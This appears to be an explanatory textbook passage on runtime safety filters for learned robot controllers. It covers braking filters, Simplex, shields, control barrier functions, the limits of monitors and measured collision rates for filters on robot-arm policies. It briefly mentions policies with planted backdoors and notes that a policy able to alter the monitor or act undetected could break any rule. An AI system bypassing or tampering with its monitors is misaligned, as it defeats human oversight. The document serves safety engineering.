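The filter allows an action only if the gap left afterwards is at least the stopping distance at the robot's new speed. Otherwise it makes the robot brake as hard as possible. If the filter checks ten times a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m between checks, so it may keep that speed only while the gap is at least 0.7 m.

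The proof uses the invariant that the gap is never smaller than the stopping distance, $v^2/8$. Suppose this holds at the start. When the filter allows an action, its check ensures that the invariant still holds afterwards. When the filter brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. At worst, the robot stops right against the box.

This proof covers every action that a policy could propose, so it does not depend on which policy is used. It would apply to the faulty policy $\pi'$ and to a network with a planted backdoor.

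### One noisy sensor

The filter has to measure the gap, though. Suppose its distance sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. These errors have no upper limit, so no margin can rule out a mistake. With a margin of three standard deviations, or 0.15 m, the filter lets the robot keep driving at 2 m/s only if the measurements indicate that at least 0.65 m will remain. It allows an action that actually leaves less than 0.5 m only if the sensor overestimates the gap by more than 0.15 m, which has a probability of about 0.135% per check.

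At ten independent checks a second, an error this large occurs on average about once every 74 seconds. Such an error does no harm in an empty corridor. But if the policy keeps pushing the robot towards a box, every check is another chance for an error, and eventually an unsafe action will get through. Boole's inequality gives no useful bound on the probability of an error over an hour of such checks.

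Doubling the margin to 0.30 m reduces the probability to about one in a billion per check, or at most one in 28,000 per hour. That figure depends on the far tail of the bell curve, which nobody has measured. If the sensor also returned its maximum range once in 100,000 readings, as in the importance sampling example, it would do so about every three hours, and no margin would help.

### Three ways to build a filter

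The braking filter is a simple case of the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A monitor checks whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe after the policy's proposed action, and switches control to the backup if it could not. For a car, the paper's monitor computes all the positions the car could reach and switches if any of them meets an obstacle.

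*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, and the main controller can be a human pilot or a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job. For example, the braking robot's backup could never get the robot to B.

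In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the learned policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks on its commands during the run, so the backup can also be a black box. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

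A second design, the shield, comes from a model of the environment. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced it for hardware circuits, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied it to learned policies. A computer treats safety as a game in which the environment may do anything that the model permits. It starts with all the safe states and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. If $\delta(g, l, a)$ is the state that follows from state $g$, observation $l$ and action $a$, the shield allows the action only if

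$$\delta(g, l, a) \in W.$$

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank with an inlet valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again. This limit follows from the rules and the model, so nobody had to work it out by hand.

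The environment model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield in the game, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The third design uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states. It resembles the barrier certificates that researchers compute from a network's weights, but it restricts the actions instead of describing one policy. If the plant follows $\dot{x} = f(x) + B(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the filter requires

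$$\nabla h(x)^\top \bigl(f(x) + B(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, so $h$ may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives this standard form, which keeps a system in the safe set forever if it starts there.

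For the braking robot, $h$ can be the gap minus the stopping distance, $d - v^2/8$. The condition on the acceleration $u$ is then

$$-v\left(1 + \frac{u}{4}\right) \ge -\alpha\left(d - \frac{v^2}{8}\right).$$

With a gap of 1 m, a speed of 2 m/s and $\alpha = 2$, this gives $u \le -2$, so the robot must already brake with at least half strength. The Simplex filter would let it continue at full speed until the gap was 0.7 m. With $\alpha = 4$, at this point the barrier function would only stop the robot from accelerating.

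### Why a filtered robot can stand still forever

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce a rule that a robot must eventually reach B, because a monitor has access only to the run so far, and there is never a moment at which stopping the robot would help. They also cannot enforce a 90% success rate, because no single run can violate it.

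Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "reach B within 100 seconds". If the robot hasn't reached B after 99 seconds, a monitor can stop it, but the deadline will still pass. Schneider also describes a rule that a seller who has received payment may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can comply without providing the service by doing nothing.

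In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues made the limits more precise in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by distinguishing actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action it could have blocked. It can therefore forbid logins for three time units after a failure, but it can't ensure that a delivery follows a request within three time units.

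A filter on a robot's actions cannot control how people move, so it cannot enforce "never touch a person" if people can walk into the robot while it is standing still. It could enforce "never touch a person while the robot is moving" if it were given a limit on how fast people can move.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that monitors can enforce some liveness properties if they can also suppress and insert actions. One such property is that any program that takes an action must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the audit happens, while letting the program run as if its actions had gone through. This doesn't work for actions with outside effects, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply. It would rarely work for a robot, which can't postpone a turn until it's clear whether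 it will reach B. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) likewise rules out halting and delaying for systems that must react immediately.

So a filter can keep a robot safe while preventing it from finishing its task. If the policy always proposes to drive straight at a box, the filter can keep the robot standing in front of it forever, like the corridor robot when a box blocked its way. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites work showing that barrier-function filters can create unwanted resting points and endless loops. Evaluators can't detect these problems from the braking proof, so they still have to measure the success rate in repeated trials with the filter switched on.

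### A proof that the robot also arrives

Schneider's result covers monitors that have no information about what could happen next. A filter can enforce more if it has a model of the plant and a backup controller that makes progress toward the goal. If a slow but proven backup can always reach B within 60 seconds, the filter can enforce the 100-second deadline by handing control to the backup while at least 60 seconds remain.

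*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller built on a similar idea. At every step, a neural network proposes a plan for the next 10 or 20 steps. The filter simulates the plan and checks that it obeys every constraint and ends in a region around the target where a simple controller is known to work. It also compares the plan's total penalty for distance from the target and effort used with that of a stored backup plan. If the proposal fails any check, the robot follows the backup, which is the rest of the previous plan plus one step of the simple controller.

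The proposal may cost slightly more than the backup, by at most a fraction $\eta$ of the cost of the step just taken. If $V_t$ is the cost of the chosen plan and $\ell_t$ is the cost of the current step, then for any network

$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - (1 - \eta)\,\ell_t.$$

Clement and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.9, so at each step the plan's cost falls by at least a tenth of that step's cost. The plan's cost can't fall below zero, so the steps' total cost is at most ten times the first plan's cost. The cost per step must therefore approach zero, and the robot must approach its target. This argument uses a decreasing quantity, like the proof that the corridor robot reaches B, but it holds however bad the network's proposals are.

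The proof assumes that the model is exact, that the robot measures its state perfectly, that it starts with a valid plan, and that the simple controller works near the target. The researchers established the last assumption for a vehicle and a robot arm, but for a quadcopter and a chain of masses they only checked it at many sample states.

The proof would hold even if the filter rejected every plan the network proposed, so it doesn't show whether the network is useful. Clement and colleagues therefore measured how often the filter used the network's plans. They ran each trained network from 3,000 random starting states and applied Hoeffding's inequality, which gave a margin of 2.5 percentage points. For the arm, the filter used 97.2% of the plans on average. With 95% confidence for each network, the expected share is at least 94.3%.

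| Robot arm | Backup plan only | Network and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the target | 100% | 100% |
| Extra cost, good first plan | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Extra cost, poor first plan | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The extra cost is measured against a conventional controller that computes a new optimal plan at every step. When the first plan was good, the arm did slightly better without the network, even though the filter accepted nearly all of the network's proposals. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the network helps. The network was valuable when the first plan was poor. Together, the network and filter took about 0.4 ms per decision, compared with an average of 35 ms for the conventional controller.

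Without the filter, the networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs, and with it they never did. But these were simulations in which the model was exactly right, and the guarantee doesn't extend to noisy measurements. Measurement errors of up to a thousandth of a radian in the arm's joint positions, with similarly small errors in its speeds, cut the conventional controller's success rate by 49 percentage points.

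### Filters on large robot models

Several groups have fitted barrier-function filters to the robot-arm network π0.5. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks with everyday objects in the arm's way. Its filter keeps the gripper away from one obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tracks moving obstacles. It uses the policy's internal attention signals to identify the object the arm is reaching for, so the method needs some access to the network. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper.

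| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Stationary | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

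The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and Agarwal counts any movement of the obstacle by more than 1 mm as a collision. Each filter prevented more than half of the collisions with little or no reduction in task success. But a robot that collides in more than a quarter of runs is far from safe, even though each filter is based on a theorem that rules out collisions.

The theorems are correct, but their assumptions don't hold on the robots. Hu and colleagues assume that an ellipsoid encloses the obstacle, but their program discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre as likely errors, so the ellipsoid can be too small. Their filter also protects only part of the arm.

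Outdated information is even more harmful. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, a filter that located the obstacle only at the start reduced the collision rate only slightly, from 76.3% to 70.8%.

Better perception alone doesn't prevent collisions either. When Agarwal gave the filter the exact shape and motion of an obstacle that moved 30 cm, the arm still collided in 18.4% of runs, compared with 22.4% using camera data and 46.0% without a filter. The filter only approximates how the arm's links will move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. If no action meets all its conditions, it carries out the policy's original action, whereas Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal rightly reports the reduction in collisions as a measured result and doesn't claim a guarantee.

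The best result comes from *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), whose filter protects the whole arm and any object it holds. With the filter, the share of collision-free runs rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success also rose. The guarantee holds only if the cameras never underestimate the size of an obstacle.

A filter can raise task success by stopping the arm from knocking over something that may then block its way to the target. It can also lower task success. Hu and colleagues observed that their filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high ones, and the policy then failed to recover. The filter causes a distribution shift here, so a success rate measured without the filter doesn't apply once it is on.

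A higher average success rate can obscure an increase in runs that avoid collisions but don't complete the task. In one of Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of these runs rose from 1.5% to 21.9%, while the share that completed the task without a collision rose from 15.1% to 52.9%.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. There were few runs, but the difference in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance.

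### What the filter needs instead

A filter that does not use the policy's internals still needs a correct model of the plant. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 0.67 m to stop from 2 m/s. A filter designed for 4 m/s² could start braking 0.5 m from the box, and the robot would hit it at 1 m/s. Designing the filter for the weakest braking the robot might have avoids this, but makes the robot slower on dry floors.

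The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. A black-box policy that works from camera images doesn't supply one, so engineers have to build a second perception system for the filter. In one of Agarwal's tests, that system misidentified the hazard in six of 624 runs, and the filter guarded against the wrong object.

The filter must have a backup that works from every state it allows. For a slow robot on wheels, stopping is usually enough, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a walking robot may fall over if it stops. The policy must also be unable to bypass the filter. Schneider lists this among his assumptions, since a program that can alter the monitor's memory or act undetected can break any rule.

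Finally, someone has to express the harm in quantities the filter can measure. This is easy for "keep 5 cm away from the glass" but hard for "handle the patient gently". Researchers have begun to train filters that take such rules in ordinary language. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters reduced collisions, but when the filters had to rely on camera images, the robots still collided in 46% to 72% of runs, depending on the task and the filter.
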